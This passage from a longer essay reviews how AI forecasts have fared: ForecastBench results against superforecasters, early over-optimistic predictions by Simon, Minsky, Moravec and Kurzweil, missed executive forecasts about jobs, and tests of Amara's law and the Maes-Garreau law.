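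A straight-line forecast is sometimes the right choice. ForecastBench measures how well AI systems predict events, using the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and what happened. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI scored 0.101 (lower is better). That month, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a steady improvement of 0.016 a year and concluded that AI would catch up in late 2026. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI had probably caught up by July 2026, a few months earlier than the straight line predicted.

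### Forecasts that came too early

In 1990, the record suggested that forecasters expect AI too soon. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous collection, contains many more examples. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

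Neither straight-line nor exponential thinking can explain these forecasts. The field was about ten years old in 1965, so Simon had hardly any record to extend. The roboticist Hans Moravec did reason exponentially, as Kurzweil recommends. In 1988 he was confident that exponential growth would produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. His hardware projection was reasonable, but he underestimated how much else was needed.

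A list of failed forecasts can't show how often forecasts fail, and this one over-represents forecasts that were too optimistic. When an enthusiast names a year and it passes, anyone can add him to the list, but a sceptic's "not in my lifetime" can't be checked for decades. The researchers' forecast of 2054 was also wrong, but only an event as conspicuous as a solved Millennium problem exposed the error.

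Kurzweil's predictions are useful because he made so many. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he judged that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct or essentially correct. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had volunteers assess his predictions for 2009 instead. In 531 judgements, the volunteers rated a prediction true or mostly true 43% of the time, and false or mostly false another 43%. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, more than half of the predictions failed.

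A score of 43% is good for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, but it is half the score Kurzweil claims for himself. It also fits poorly with his theory, because he had allowed for acceleration and many of the things he described had not arrived by 2019.

The promise of driverless cars for everyone by 2017 is a familiar modern example of a forecast that was too optimistic. Cars that could drive themselves most of the time came fairly soon, but they also had to handle rare situations, which took much longer.

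Some executives' forecasts also missed their dates. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would write 90% of code within six months. The next month the company's head of information security, Jason Clinton, said he expected AI employees with their own accounts and roles inside large firms within a year. A year later, Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be* (2026) called both men wrong and executives in general desperate salesmen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), another anonymous project, has settled five loud predictions and counts four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that it would soon make radiologists unnecessary.

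Todd's verdict on company heads is milder than the Ledger's, largely because he records how late a predicted event was, while the Ledger records whether it happened by its date. An executive whose six-month promises each take twelve months misses every deadline, but someone who planned on his forecasts would have been better prepared than someone who relied on the superforecasters.

People don't generally expect technology to progress slowly, either. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also thought machines would be removing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by then, but the actual amount was about 10,000. The same people who doubted that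 an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal expected very rapid growth elsewhere, so their mistake was about which technology would grow quickly.

Individual forecasters did no better than either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours both algorithms.

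### Output and jobs

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on national output and employment by now, and they have been right. Todd, for example, wrote that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Their success is fairly weak evidence of insight, because a forecaster who never expects anything to change would also have been right.

Those running the AI companies expected more. Altman had warned that whole categories of jobs could vanish, and Amodei that half of entry-level office jobs were at risk. Both softened their warnings in 2026. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* quotes Altman as "delighted to be wrong", and reports that the Yale Budget Lab had found no major shifts in the jobs most exposed to AI. According to Wolfe's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026), Altman said his company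 had been about right on technology but "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". The economist David Autor thought the heads of these companies might have noticed how slowly the labour market was changing, or realised that promising to destroy the economy was bad business. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

It is unclear whether the small effects will last. A survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about growth under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that moderate progress would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth over five years, and that even with rapid progress only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4%. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses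 from AI*, stresses that the fastest scenarios would bring growth not seen since the Second World War and push people out of the labour force. The outcome depends on which scenario comes true, and the record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that forecasters have given too little weight to the rapid one.

### Amara's law

Technologists have a saying that seems to cover both kinds of error. Roy Amara, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute and the Institute for the Future, held that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) argues that this happens because excited people forget the mundane obstacles that delay a technology's first effects and overlook how its consequences compound.

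Kurzweil's explanation, that people overlook compounding, doesn't produce Amara's law by itself. Someone who extends today's rate of change in a straight line will never overestimate an accelerating technology, even in the first year. Amara's law also requires excitement, which makes the line too steep at the start. Suppose a technology's total effect after t years is 2^t − 1, and an enthusiast expects it to grow by 10 a year. After one year she expects 10 and gets 1, and after five she expects 50 and gets 31. The effect passes her forecast in the sixth year, and after ten years she expects 100 and gets 1,023.

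Amara's law is hard to test because Amara did not say how long the short run lasts. If a forecast proves too high, its defender can say that the long run hasn't come yet. The forecasts of 2025 and 2026 fit the law only in part. Company heads overestimated AI's early effect on jobs, as the law predicts. But most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do within a year or two, and Simon overestimated what it would be able to do within twenty. Those two errors are the opposite of what the law predicts, though Amara was speaking of a technology's effects rather than its abilities.

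Nobody seems to have tested Amara's law directly on forecasts of technology. In the closest study, which is about economies, the economists Halperin and Mazlish analysed average forecasts for 89 countries, some going back to 1989, to see how people respond to news. Forecasters revised their numbers too little at horizons of a year or less and too much at horizons of two years or more. If people treated good news about AI the same way, they would expect too little of next year and too much of the distant future, which is the reverse of Amara's law.

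The LEAP panel seems to have revised too little in the short run. It underestimated AI's performance on the programming test in December 2025, and by May METR's horizon had nearly reached the panel's forecast for the end of the year. Its longer-term views moved only modestly. Asked nine months apart how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8, experts raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasters can easily over-react to news about an economy, because one that grows unusually fast one year usually slows again. But a technology has no normal rate of progress to return to, and the forecasters who guessed too low were the ones who expected AI to return to one.

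### Within the forecaster's own lifetime

Some people suspect that forecasts of AI depend less on evidence than on the forecaster's wish to live to see it. According to the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at about the latest date they could still be alive. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, so the law fits him only if he is right that medicine will soon extend life.

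Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this in 2012 on a collection of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. If the law held, the predicted dates should have clustered just before the forecasters could expect to die, but they didn't. Instead, more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* cites a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that twenty years is the "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is soon enough to be interesting and late enough for several breakthroughs to happen first.

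AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a later check on the same kind of data. Under the law, older people should expect AI sooner because they have fewer years left. The correlation between forecasters' ages and the number of years they predicted until AI was −0.017, so age accounted for almost none of the variation in the forecasts (about 0.03%). Some other influence could be hiding a real effect, and this was not an independent sample.

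Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced another well-known result from the same paper to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The result was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which would have meant that knowing about AI doesn't help people predict it. Published predictions also come from an unusual group, because people who think AI is centuries away seldom spend a career on it or write an article saying so. This alone would make published dates earlier than the dates people in general would give, whatever their age.
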